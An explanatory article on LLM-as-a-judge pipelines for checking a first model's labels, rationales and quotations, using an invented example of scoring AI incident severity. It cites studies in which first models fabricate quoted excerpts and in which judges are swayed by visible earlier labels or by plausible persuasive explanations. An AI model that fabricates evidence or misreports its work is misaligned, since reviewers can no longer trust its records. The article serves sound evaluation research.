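# Using a second language model to check a first model's labels, rationales and scores

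## What the second model is asked to check

A large language model (LLM) can sort texts into categories or score them on a scale when given the text and the rules in a prompt. Political scientists use LLMs to code party manifestos, legal researchers use them to track how courts treat earlier rulings, and AI safety researchers use them to rate the harm in reported accidents. The collections often run to thousands of texts, too many for most teams to read by hand, so some projects use a second model, usually called a judge, to check the first model's work.

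The rules come from a codebook, a document that defines each category and its boundaries. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of political event coding, treats codebooks as measurement rules that every coder, human or model, has to follow. A checker has little to examine if the first model, which does the classifying, returns only a label. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), the legal classifier had to give its reasoning and a word-for-word excerpt with every prediction so that reviewers could go through its decisions. A full record therefore contains the source text, the label or score, the rationale (the first model's stated reason for the label) and the cited evidence (the passages the first model quotes or points to).

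First models make enough mistakes to justify a second check. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) found that single-pass labels on transcripts of one-to-one tutoring agreed poorly and unevenly with the reference labels, especially where the label depended on the speaker's intent. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) mentions both invented details and scores that fall in a narrow band of the scale.

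Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice of grading one model's output with another "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted a cheap substitute for human raters that would also explain its scores. They found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. That figure doesn't apply to checking a label against a quotation, which is a different task from picking the better of two chatbot answers.

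### Two calls that do not check each other

A pipeline can use two model calls without either one checking the other. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes one such pipeline, the first design of the AI Incident Tracker. The tracker takes its texts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems. For each incident, a first call to Claude Sonnet summarised the raw reports, identified the harms and assigned risk categories. A second call rated how severe those harms were in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement.

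The second call received only structured information about the harms and produced a new severity rating, without checking the first call's output. Mylius left out the commentary in the original reports because it had contributed to misclassifications. This keeps a reporter's tone from influencing the rating, but it doesn't protect against errors in the first call. If the first call misses an injury, the second rates the incident as if nobody was hurt, because nothing in its input could reveal the mistake.

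The tool stored a short justification for every decision, which let a person trace errors afterwards. Mylius's spot-checks suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and he thought automated checking could reduce these errors. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), on which two points is half the range. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and a 2026 pilot compared several models with human experts on the same task.

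The following sections all use an invented example, loosely modelled on the tracker. A first model gives each of 2,000 AI incident reports one overall severity score from 1 to 5, with a rationale and at least one quotation. A judge then labels each score "supported" or "unsupported", and finds 1,720 of them supported. A score counts as supported when the cited evidence justifies it under the codebook, which is only one of several things a reader might want to know about the score.

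### Five questions about one record

People who say that a judge "verified" a label may have any of these in mind:

1. Does the quoted passage exist in the source?
2. Does the passage support the label?
3. Does the rationale apply the codebook correctly?
4. Is the label right?
5. Did the stated reason actually produce the label?

In one of the 2,000 incident reports, a warehouse robot failed to detect a worker and struck her arm. Doctors at a hospital set her broken wrist, and she returned to full duties six weeks later. The operator shut down twelve other robots for two days. Suppose the codebook gives a 3 to an injury that needs medical treatment but leaves no lasting disability, and a 4 to one that leaves a lasting disability. Suppose also that coders must score only actual harm, not potential harm. The right score is then 3. A first model might return any of the four records below, all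 with that score.

| Record | Quotation exists? | Quotation supports a 3? | Rationale follows the codebook? | Label right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound:** quotes the treatment and the return to work; the reason is a treated injury without lasting disability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Irrelevant quotation:** quotes the shutdown of the twelve robots; same reason | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Invented quotation:** quotes a surgeon who predicts a full recovery, though the incident report mentions no surgeon; same reason | No | No | Yes | Yes |
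| **Misapplied rule:** quotes the treatment and the return to work; the reason is that the robot could have killed her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Comparing the scores with an expert's would give all four records full marks. The fifth question has no column because none of the four records contains its answer.

A plain text search can check whether a quotation exists, so no second model is needed. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer 67 veterinary questions with excerpts from research articles, then looked for each excerpt on the lines the model had cited. Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched exactly 93% of the time, and Mistral Small 4's only 42%. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, but Mistral Small 4 had fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts in whole or in part. It makes sense to ignore capitalization and stray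 symbols in the search, then look more closely at the remaining mismatches.

A quotation can be real and still not fully support the claim it is attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models to answer 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines and to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached one to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one case the model wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation covered only the aspirin and the dose, not the twelfth week.

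Most of the shortfall was of this partial kind. If partial support counts, Claude Opus 5's figure goes from 37.1% to 97.7%, so a two-way verdict needs a rule about partial support before anyone runs it. In the running example a partly supported score is unsupported: a passage that mentions the broken wrist and leaves out the recovery can't by itself tell a 3 from a 4. (A model judged support in this study too. Two of the paper's authors, working without sight of its verdicts, labelled 70 cases and agreed with it closely.)

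A claim can also be judged "unsupported" for two different reasons. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, they found enough evidence to raise the fully supported share to 85.1%. The model had usually read enough evidence for its claim but quoted too little of it. In other cases the text doesn't contain enough evidence, so choosing better quotations can't help. In *EviDial*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in depression interviews, where the usual test compares a model's symptom labels with scores from a clinical questionnaire. A model might answer "no sleep disturbance" and match the questionnaire even though nobody in the interview mentioned sleep.

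Across three models and four ways of prompting, between 69.2% and 96.9% of the labels that matched the questionnaire lacked sufficient evidence in the interview. Requiring a decisive quotation from the patient, as one of the prompts did, did not reduce the rate of correct but unsupported labels. The test covered only 87 patient-symptom pairs, used lightweight models and ran each condition once. A panel of models provided the reference for "sufficient evidence", but when the researchers rescored the cases that also had human annotations against those annotations, the average unsupported share fell only slightly, from 81.8% to 79.1%.

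It is less clear how far this carries over to incident reports. A clinical questionnaire records things that the interview may never cover, so the mismatch comes partly from the data. The gap should be smaller when experts score an incident from the same text as the model. But a first model can still easily give a severity score of 1 both to a report that states "nobody was hurt" and to one that doesn't mention injuries, even though only the explicit statement supports a low score.

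The third question, about the codebook, involves the rationale because a model can reach the expected label without using the written definitions. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) raised the early concern that, even with full instructions in the prompt, a model may rely on the general idea of "protest" or "violence" it learned in training. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) tested this by giving codebook entries different labels, so that the definition conflicted with the familiar name or the worked examples. The models rarely treated the reassigned definitions as authoritative. In the warehouse case, a first model with an everyday notion of "moderate" severity would often give a score of 3 anyway. The problem would arise with a near miss, because the everyday notion allows the model to consider what might have happened and the codebook forbids it.

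*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026; F1 is a common accuracy score for classifiers) points out that agreement with reference labels can't reveal this. Disagreement is ambiguous because the model may have broken a clear rule, the codebook may lack a distinction the case needs, or the reference label may itself be doubtful. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) adds that a more accurate model doesn't remove the bias caused by an incomplete definition. A judge working from the same codebook would presumably pass that bias along.

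Some items have more than one defensible label. The classifier in *Validate Your Authority* labeled a court's treatment of an earlier ruling, In re Matthews, as "criticized or questioned", while the reference label was "not followed". Both labels fit, because the court complained about the earlier rule's results and then declined to apply it. A second model that approved the classifier's label would be marked wrong against the reference, even though its verdict was reasonable.

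A label can also be well supported but wrong. Suppose that a later article, outside the database, reports that the warehouse worker never regained her grip. The true severity is then 4, although the incident report still supports a 3. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a claim fully supported by a guideline may be wrong because the guideline is out of date. Anyone who asks whether a label is "right" therefore has to specify whether they mean true or supported by the text. The human reviewers in the tracker's pilot had to judge labels only by the text, and the running example follows the same rule.

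A judge can check whether the stated reason fits the label, but this does not show whether the reason produced the label. A judge prompt in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), for instance, assigns a zero whenever the reasoning points to one label and the answer states another. The prompt also includes a warning that a model may have reached the correct label "by luck", but a coherent explanation written around a lucky guess would look the same to the judge as a real one. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) classifies what rationales state and makes no claim about which computation led to the verdict, because the rationale cannot show this. It also records cases in which the verdict and the rationale contradicted each other, but does not measure how common they were. Other experiments, covered in a later section, test whether rationales are faithful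 by changing the input and seeing whether the label changes.

For the 2,000 incident reports, a text search can check whether the quotations exist, and the judge can check whether they support the labels. The judge can also assess how the first model used the codebook, preferably as a separate item, because a single verdict on both would not show which one failed. Only a comparison with careful human coders can establish whether the labels are right, and the judge cannot answer the fifth question from the record.

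### What 1,720 approvals can mean

The judge approved 86% of the scores. The share that is supported may be different, because the judge makes two kinds of mistakes, which have different consequences.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge by two rates, with human raters' verdicts as the standard. Sensitivity is the share of labels the raters consider supported that the judge approves. Specificity is the share of labels the raters consider unsupported that the judge rejects. A judge with low specificity is lenient, meaning it approves labels it should reject. A judge that approves everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, and it reports 100% support however many of the first model's labels are unsupported.

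The third quantity is the base rate, the share of labels that are truly supported. Without it, a judge's overall accuracy is hard to interpret. If 90% of the labels are supported, a judge that approves every label is right 90% of the time but catches none of the unsupported ones.

Two made-up scenarios lead to the same 1,720 approvals.

| | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Truly supported scores (base rate) | 1,800 (90%) | 1,600 (80%) |
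| Sensitivity | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 50% |
| Supported scores approved | 1,710 | 1,520 |
| Unsupported scores approved | 10 | 200 |
| Total approved | 1,720 | 1,720 |

The reported 86% is too low with the careful judge, because it wrongly rejects 90 supported scores and passes only 10 unsupported ones. The figure is too high with the lenient judge, and 200 badly evidenced severity scores enter the database as approved. The team can't tell from the 1,720 verdicts which scenario it is in. It needs a calibration set, a sample of scores that both humans and the judge have labelled, to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

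## Labelling again from scratch or reviewing the first label

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on the task it is given, so a team has to choose that task before measuring the judge's errors. In blind relabelling, the judge labels the text without seeing the first model's label or rationale, and a program compares the two labels. In review, the judge sees the first model's label and either accepts or rejects it, or gives a replacement label. The judge can also be the first model, called a second time.

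| Design | What a disagreement means | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind relabelling | Two readings of the text differ; either may be wrong, or the text may be ambiguous | A full second labelling, plus people to settle disagreements | Errors both models make; a bad quotation behind a matching label |
| Review, accept or reject | The judge found a fault in the record | One call with a short output, plus people to handle rejections | Convincing errors; harm that the first model never quoted |
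| Review with power to revise | The judge prefers another label and puts it in the data | One call with a longer output | The judge's own mistakes, which enter the data as corrections |
| Self-review | The model's second answer differs from its first | One call, with no second model to set up | Errors that come from how the model reads the codebook |

### Blind relabelling

Blind relabelling would pass all four warehouse records in the previous section, because the program compares only the scores. But relabelling can catch errors where the first model left out relevant evidence. Suppose the last paragraph of the incident report mentions a second worker who lost a finger, and the first model quoted only the passages about the wrist. Those quotations support a 3, so a judge that reads only the quotations will approve that score. A judge that scores the whole report from scratch should return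 a 4.

A mismatch doesn't show which model is wrong, or whether either is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that different models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. Some disagreements are therefore hard cases, and the person who settles them may end up rewriting the codebook.

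Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models share errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three LLM judges 84 items that another model had got wrong with high confidence. Each judge made the same error on at least 80. High-confidence errors aren't typical, and the paper considers the possibility that the written criteria pointed clearly to an answer that the human raters had not given. In that case, a third or fourth model given the same criteria would probably make the same error.

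### Review with an accept or reject verdict

The running example uses this design. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model labels, a verifier scores the labels, and people redo a subset chosen by those scores. Rejecting a correct label then wastes somebody's time but doesn't damage the data, while approving a wrong label leaves the error in the data.

Judges can differ enormously in how they divide their errors between these two kinds. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems, of which it got 52 right. Three judges then reviewed the same 100 solutions. Treating a right answer as the equivalent of a supported label gives these rates:

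| Judge | Right answers approved (sensitivity) | Wrong answers rejected (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself | 34 of 52 (65%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another model family | 51 of 52 (98%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, too weak to solve the problems | 52 of 52 (100%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |

If these rates carried over to 2,000 severity scores, of which 1,800 were truly supported, self-review would send people about 790 rejected scores, 170 of them actually unsupported. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, people would get only about 150 rejected scores, 110 of them unsupported, but about 90 unsupported scores would be accepted instead of 30. Llama would catch only about eight of the 200 unsupported scores. The choice between self-review and gpt-oss-20b depends on how much time the team has to read rejected scores.

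This was a small pilot, and a fault in Tanveer's program affects the gpt-oss-20b row. The program counted unreadable reviews as approvals, and 16% of that judge's reviews were unreadable, so the judge may be stricter than it appears. Unreadable reviews should have their own category.

### Review with power to revise

A revising judge produces the final label. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) calculates the final number of correct answers as the original number, plus the errors the judge corrects, minus the correct answers it changes to wrong ones. In the paper's example, Haiku-5-5 answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and two other models each reviewed its answers and could change them. Both reviewers had scored 803 when they answered alone.

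| | Haiku-4-5 as judge | GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 786 | 786 |
| Errors repaired | 98 | 93 |
| Correct answers spoiled | 122 | 66 |
| Correct after review | 762 | 813 |

Haiku-4-5 repaired slightly more errors but still made the answers worse overall. Its own labelling score of 803 didn't predict this, so a builder can't choose a revising judge by how well the model labels on its own.

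Even a clear gain may not justify the design. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested 48 pairs of open-weight models on maths, general knowledge, code and reasoning, with each model reviewing the other. When Qwen3-8B reviewed the maths answers of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 points. But Qwen3-8B answering alone was another 6.4 points better, so the team would have done better to skip the first model. Review beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of 96 arrangements, mainly because judges tended to keep the answer they had been shown, even when they could solve the problem themselves. (The next section deals with this pull, called anchoring.)

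The same two models did better when neither saw the other's answer and a small classifier chose between their answers. This was 4.2 points more accurate than having the stronger model review the weaker one, and 2.7 points more accurate than having the weaker model review the stronger one. The classifier needs labelled examples for training, but a rule that used no labels and took the answer with the higher token probability scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone.

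Zhang and Shrestha also estimated compute as model size times the number of tokens read and written. Review used 2.6 to 2.8 times as much compute as one call to the stronger model, and the pair of independent answers used 1.9 times as much. For incident reports, review could easily use less compute than blind relabelling. The judges in the study read a long solution and wrote another, whereas a judge that checks a severity score may read two quotations and write 50 words. Blind relabelling requires reading the whole incident report again.

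### The same model reviewing itself

A second call to the first model is easy to set up, but the model has the same training and will probably interpret the codebook the same way. Song tested how much this matters by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Any two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their combined findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Starting a fresh session, without the conversation in which the model had written the text, made no significant difference.

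One fresh review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the mixed pair may have done better only because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. An automatic matcher determined which errors counted as found, and nobody checked its output by hand.

Self-review did almost nothing to improve models' answers to Zhang and Shrestha's maths and knowledge questions. Four models reviewed their own answers to sets of 500 questions, and each ended within five questions of its original score. However, the most detailed study of codebook labelling found the opposite when a model checked its own labels.

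### Large gains on tutoring transcripts

*AI Annotation Orchestration* used 1,881 utterances from 30 online maths tutoring sessions held by text chat. The codebook had eleven categories of tutor behaviour, such as "giving hint", "prompting" and "revoicing" (restating the student's idea), and each tutor utterance got the one category that fit best. Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each labelled the data. Each model then reviewed its own labels and those of the other two, which made six pairs of different models. In these pairs, the reviewing model saw the codebook, the utterance and the first model's rationale, and either kept or revised the label.

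The researchers measured agreement with reference labels using Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The mean kappa was 0.32 for the unverified labels, 0.64 after self-review and 0.44 after review by another model. Labels that depend on the tutor's intent gained most from self-review. "Giving praise" and "emotional support", which models can recognise from the wording, already had kappas above 0.60 and gained little.

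The average for review by another model covers both gains and losses:

| Judge | First model | Reported effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Claude | Often higher, especially for explanations and questions that probe the student's thinking |
| Claude | GPT | Lower on several categories in one passage, consistently higher on reasoning categories in another |
| Claude | Gemini | Often lower |
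| GPT | Gemini | Often lower |
| GPT | Claude | Not discussed separately |
| Gemini | GPT | Not discussed separately |

Besides the contradiction about Claude and GPT, the paper gives inconsistent mean kappas after self-review. It reports 0.77 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT, and puts all three models above 0.60, so the overall mean should be at least 0.70. The paper gives it as 0.64, which would require Claude's mean to be about 0.42.

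The reference labels are a bigger problem, because one of the tested models helped to make them. The first author labelled all the transcripts, and then Gemini 2.5 Flash did the same. They disagreed on 501 utterances. For these, another person chose between the two labels without knowing which was the human's, and picked Gemini's 53% of the time. Where the author and Gemini agreed, their label became the reference without further checks.

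Gemini's labels therefore matched the reference on all 1,380 undisputed utterances and on about 267 of the disputed ones, or 88% of all utterances. The first author's labels matched on about 86%. The researchers acknowledge a possible bias towards the models but reply that Gemini did not do substantially better than the others as a first model. After self-review, however, Gemini had the higher of the two means that the paper gives. It is also odd that one set of Gemini labels matched 88% of the reference while another, made with a similar prompt, agreed with it poorly. Averaging kappa over categories gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, which may explain some of the gap.

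Settling only the disagreements also leaves every shared error in place. Bui and Mai compared two ways of picking the figure to publish for each of 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. The two methods agreed on 43 reports. Each was right on only eight of the 48, so at least 35 of the agreed figures were wrong. This is an extreme case because both methods drew on the same model's calculations, but a human coder and Gemini applying the same codebook can also make the same mistake.

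Self-review may still have helped. The increase from 0.32 to 0.64 is large, and Claude and GPT were not used to produce the reference labels. But some of the increase could come from models converging on the interpretation that Gemini and the first author shared, and the study can't separate that from real improvement.

### A second-level judge that made verdicts worse

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, also had models review and revise their own verdicts. The models judged 534 items, mostly chatbot answers, in eight sets. They gave each item one of two verdicts, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", with an explanation. In a second call, each model received the original task and its own full output, with an instruction to correct any errors in the reasoning or the verdict. The study tested six models, each with three versions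 of the original prompt.

Nearly all the combinations got worse. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost about 0.01 in F1 score, and two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, lost the most. Biskupski and Kleber concluded that the approach is ineffective.

In both studies, the model reviewed its own labels and could revise them, so the choice of design can't explain why one found a doubling and the other a decline. One likely reason is the number of errors there were to repair. GPT-4o's first verdicts reached an F1 of 0.96, while the tutoring labels started at a kappa of 0.32. A judge that repairs half of all wrong labels and spoils 3% of the right ones would raise the number of right labels in a set of 1,000 from 500 to 735, but would lower it from 960 to about 951.

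That can't be the whole explanation, because the small models had more errors to repair than GPT-4o and still lost the most. Weaker models may be worse at reviewing, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are newer than any model in the second-level experiment. The instructions also differed. The tutoring models had to go back to the codebook's definitions and examples before deciding, whereas the second-level judge was told more generally to look for errors.

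If anything, the difference in the number of categories should produce the opposite result. With two possible verdicts, any change to a wrong one corrects it, while a model with eleven categories can replace one wrong label with another. A single person wrote all the reference labels in the second-level experiment, which is also a weakness. Nobody has run both procedures on the same items with labels that people made without a model's help, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes.

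### Choosing a design

A team that wants to know whether the cited evidence supports its labels should have a different model review each label and accept or reject it. Blind relabelling can't answer that question because the second model never sees the evidence the first one cited. Blind relabelling is better when the team is worried that the labels themselves are wrong, particularly if the first model may have overlooked something in the text. People should then settle the disagreements and read a sample of the matches, because errors that both models make will be among them.

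A judge should be allowed to revise labels only if, on the calibration set, it corrects more labels than it makes wrong, and the revised labels are better than those the judge gives without seeing the first model's. A model's review of its own labels is best treated as part of the first model's work. It may improve the labels, and the calibration set can show whether it does, but a report shouldn't describe it as a second opinion.

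Teams that want both a blind label and a review should make two separate calls. Zhang and Shrestha tried getting both from one prompt by having the judge write down its own label before considering the first model's. They found that the supposedly independent answer was often the first model's, because that answer was already in the prompt. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) adds that when a judge commits to a wrong answer, the error can then persist.

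### A specimen prompt

The judge in the running example could work from the following instructions. A text search has already confirmed that the quotations exist.

```
Check whether the quotations below support a severity score.
The score may be right or wrong.

You will receive the codebook, the score and the quotations.
Use only the quotations as evidence. Do not guess what the
rest of the incident report contains.

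1. List the actual harm that the quotations establish.
2. Read the codebook entry for this score and for the scores
   directly above and below it.
3. Decide whether the quotations meet the entry for this score
   and rule out its neighbours.

supported:    the quotations do both.
unsupported:  they leave out or contradict something the
              entry requires, or they also fit a neighbour.
cannot_tell:  the quotations contradict each other, or the
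              codebook does not cover the case.

Do not suggest another score.

Return these fields in this order:
harm_established
missing_or_conflicting
reason (50 words at most)
verdict
```

The prompt leaves out the rest of the incident report so that the judge can't approve a score because of a passage the first model never quoted. It also leaves out the first model's rationale because a persuasive one can sway the judge. A separate call can include the rationale and check whether it follows the codebook. The prompt asks for the verdict last because Biskupski and Kleber found that prompts asking for the verdict before the explanation did slightly worse on average.

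The "cannot_tell" option needs testing with cases where it is the right answer. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges tend to pick a side even when the evidence conflicts and their instructions allow them to say so. Making the judge list the evidence on both sides in an earlier call roughly halved the problem, though for the strongest judge most of the apparent gain came from reporting conflict indiscriminately. In the running example, "cannot_tell" cases go to a person and count as unsupported, so the totals have only two categories.

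For the warehouse record that quotes only the shutdown of the robots, a good judge would return something like this:

```
harm_established:        twelve robots out of service for two days
missing_or_conflicting:  no injury, treatment or recovery mentioned
reason:                  A 3 requires an injury that needed medical
                         treatment. The quotation describes only
                         an interruption to operations.
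verdict:                 unsupported
```

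## How a visible score or rationale sways the judge

The specimen prompt hides the first model's rationale from the judge but shows the score, because the judge needs the score to check whether the evidence supports it. The first model can therefore still influence the review of its own work through the score, and through the rationale too if the review includes it.

Several studies from 2026 measured how much judges change their verdicts when they see an earlier score, explanation or label. None tested judges on comparing quotations with a codebook, so some results apply to that task much better than others.

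### A low score from an earlier round

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people what percentage of African countries were in the UN. People guessed 25% if they had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% if they had seen it stop at 65. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in eight judge models.

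The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of decent quality, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Every judge scored every text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In the baseline condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. A second prompt added a note that the text was a revision. A third included that note, an attempt number and a score supposedly from an earlier evaluation. The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to 3.99, without telling the judges that it was unrelated to the text.

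| Judge | Change in mean score, third prompt against baseline | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B's change in score is statistically compatible with zero. The sizes of the changes are uncertain because the 192,000 calls covered only 20 texts. Claude's true change could be anywhere from a quarter of a point to more than a full point. Scores for code reviews hardly changed (−0.05 on average), while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3.

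The third prompt added an attempt number as well as the earlier score, so comparing it with the revision notice doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the score itself. On one creative-writing text, which the researchers chose because it showed a strong effect, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with the third prompt. An earlier score of 1.0 lowered the new score about as much as a 3.9 did, which suggests that the drop came from the indication of an earlier failure, whatever the earlier score's value. But on a summarisation text, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27, so the value mattered there.

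A second test in the same paper is closer to the running example. A compliance system had used Llama-3-8B to classify 441 messages from messaging campaigns as compliant, drifting or prohibited. Llama's labels matched the human labels only about half the time. GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 messages that Llama had got wrong.

| GPT-4.1's answer on 222 misclassified messages | Nothing shown | Revision notice | Wrong label shown as well |
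|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct label | 48 | 51 | 25 |
| Repeated the wrong label | 146 | 146 | 181 |

Showing GPT-4.1 Llama's wrong labels roughly halved how often it disagreed with them, from 76 of 222 to 41. In an accept-or-reject review, its specificity (the share of wrong labels it rejects) would fall from 34% to 18%. Hiding the labels is only a partial fix, though, because GPT-4.1 still repeated two thirds of Llama's mistakes when it couldn't see them.

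For the 219 messages that Llama had classified correctly, the researchers planted one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, and showed it to GPT-4.1. The number of correct answers fell from 167 to 150, and the number that matched the planted label rose from 25 to 41, so the planted label gained almost as many answers as the correct one lost. The label itself must have had an effect, because the attempt number gives no hint about which of the two wrong labels to choose.

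This second test carries over well to text classification because it used real messages, human labels and a fixed set of categories. Its main limitation is that GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label. In an ordinary review most labels are correct, and seeing them would presumably prevent some of the judge's own mistakes. The test therefore shows that a visible label lowers specificity, but not how it affects overall accuracy.

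The 0-to-5 experiment is less directly useful for severity scores. It tested only low numbers on fairly good texts, so it doesn't show whether a visible 5 would raise the judge's score for an incident that deserves a 3. I expect it would somewhat, but the size of the effect could be quite different from that in the experiment.

### An explanation that sounds right

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 multimodal judges, models that accept images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-level scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of these questions, 96 of them incorrectly, and also wrote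 the explanations. The image, question and answer stayed the same while the explanation changed.

| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Vacuous: generic talk of careful examination | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Plain: an ordinary justification of the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning: the steps written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
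| Persuasive: a rewrite using one of 41 persuasion techniques | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Mismatched: the reasoning for a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain justification lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and persuasive rewrites lowered it by 12.5. The rewrites used techniques such as threats, flattery and appeals to authority, but those that added more rhetoric had no greater effect. Filtering pushy language out of rationales would therefore do little. Vacuous text made the judges slightly stricter, so they weren't just reacting to the presence of an explanation. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when given a plausible explanation.

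The judges also rejected fewer right answers, which raises the question of whether they became worse at telling right from wrong or just easier to please. Signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how convincing each answer is and accepts those above some threshold. Explanations could lower the threshold, so that more answers of both kinds pass. They could also make right and wrong answers look more alike, which is a loss of discrimination. Cai and colleagues calculated both from the rejection rates:

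```
discrimination:  d' = z(wrong answers rejected) - z(right answers rejected)
threshold:       c  = [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)] / 2
```

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher c means a stricter judge. At the average rates in the table, a plain explanation lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 and raises d' from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and found averages of −0.39 in c and +0.04 in d'. The judges' threshold clearly fell, but the interval for the change in d' runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest loss of discrimination is also possible.

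A team that looks only at accuracy can easily miss a lower threshold. Across the 14 judges, accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra right answers they accepted nearly made up for the extra wrong ones. Accuracy could even rise in a collection where most labels are supported. For example, if 1,800 of 2,000 severity scores are supported, the average rates imply that adding a plain explanation would raise accuracy from 73% to 82%, but would also raise the number of unsupported scores the judge approves from about 115 to about 141.

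Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions. Both rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, although Luna rejected slightly fewer on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs. Open-weight models lost about 20 points on average, far more than most of the proprietary ones.

The 13-point figure shouldn't be used directly in an estimate for incident reports. These judges already had trouble with the images, and most of them ran with little or no reasoning. On a set of easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected only from 84% to 77%. Checking whether a quotation mentions a hospital is probably closer to these easier questions.

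### The same question without images

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, ran a text-only version. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got only 23% right. Ten judges then assessed the answers, with and without Qwen's reasoning. Converted into shares of the wrong and the right answers, the results for four of the judges are:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, without → with reasoning | Right answers approved, without → with reasoning |
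|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 84% → 96% |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 89% → 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 91% → 56% |

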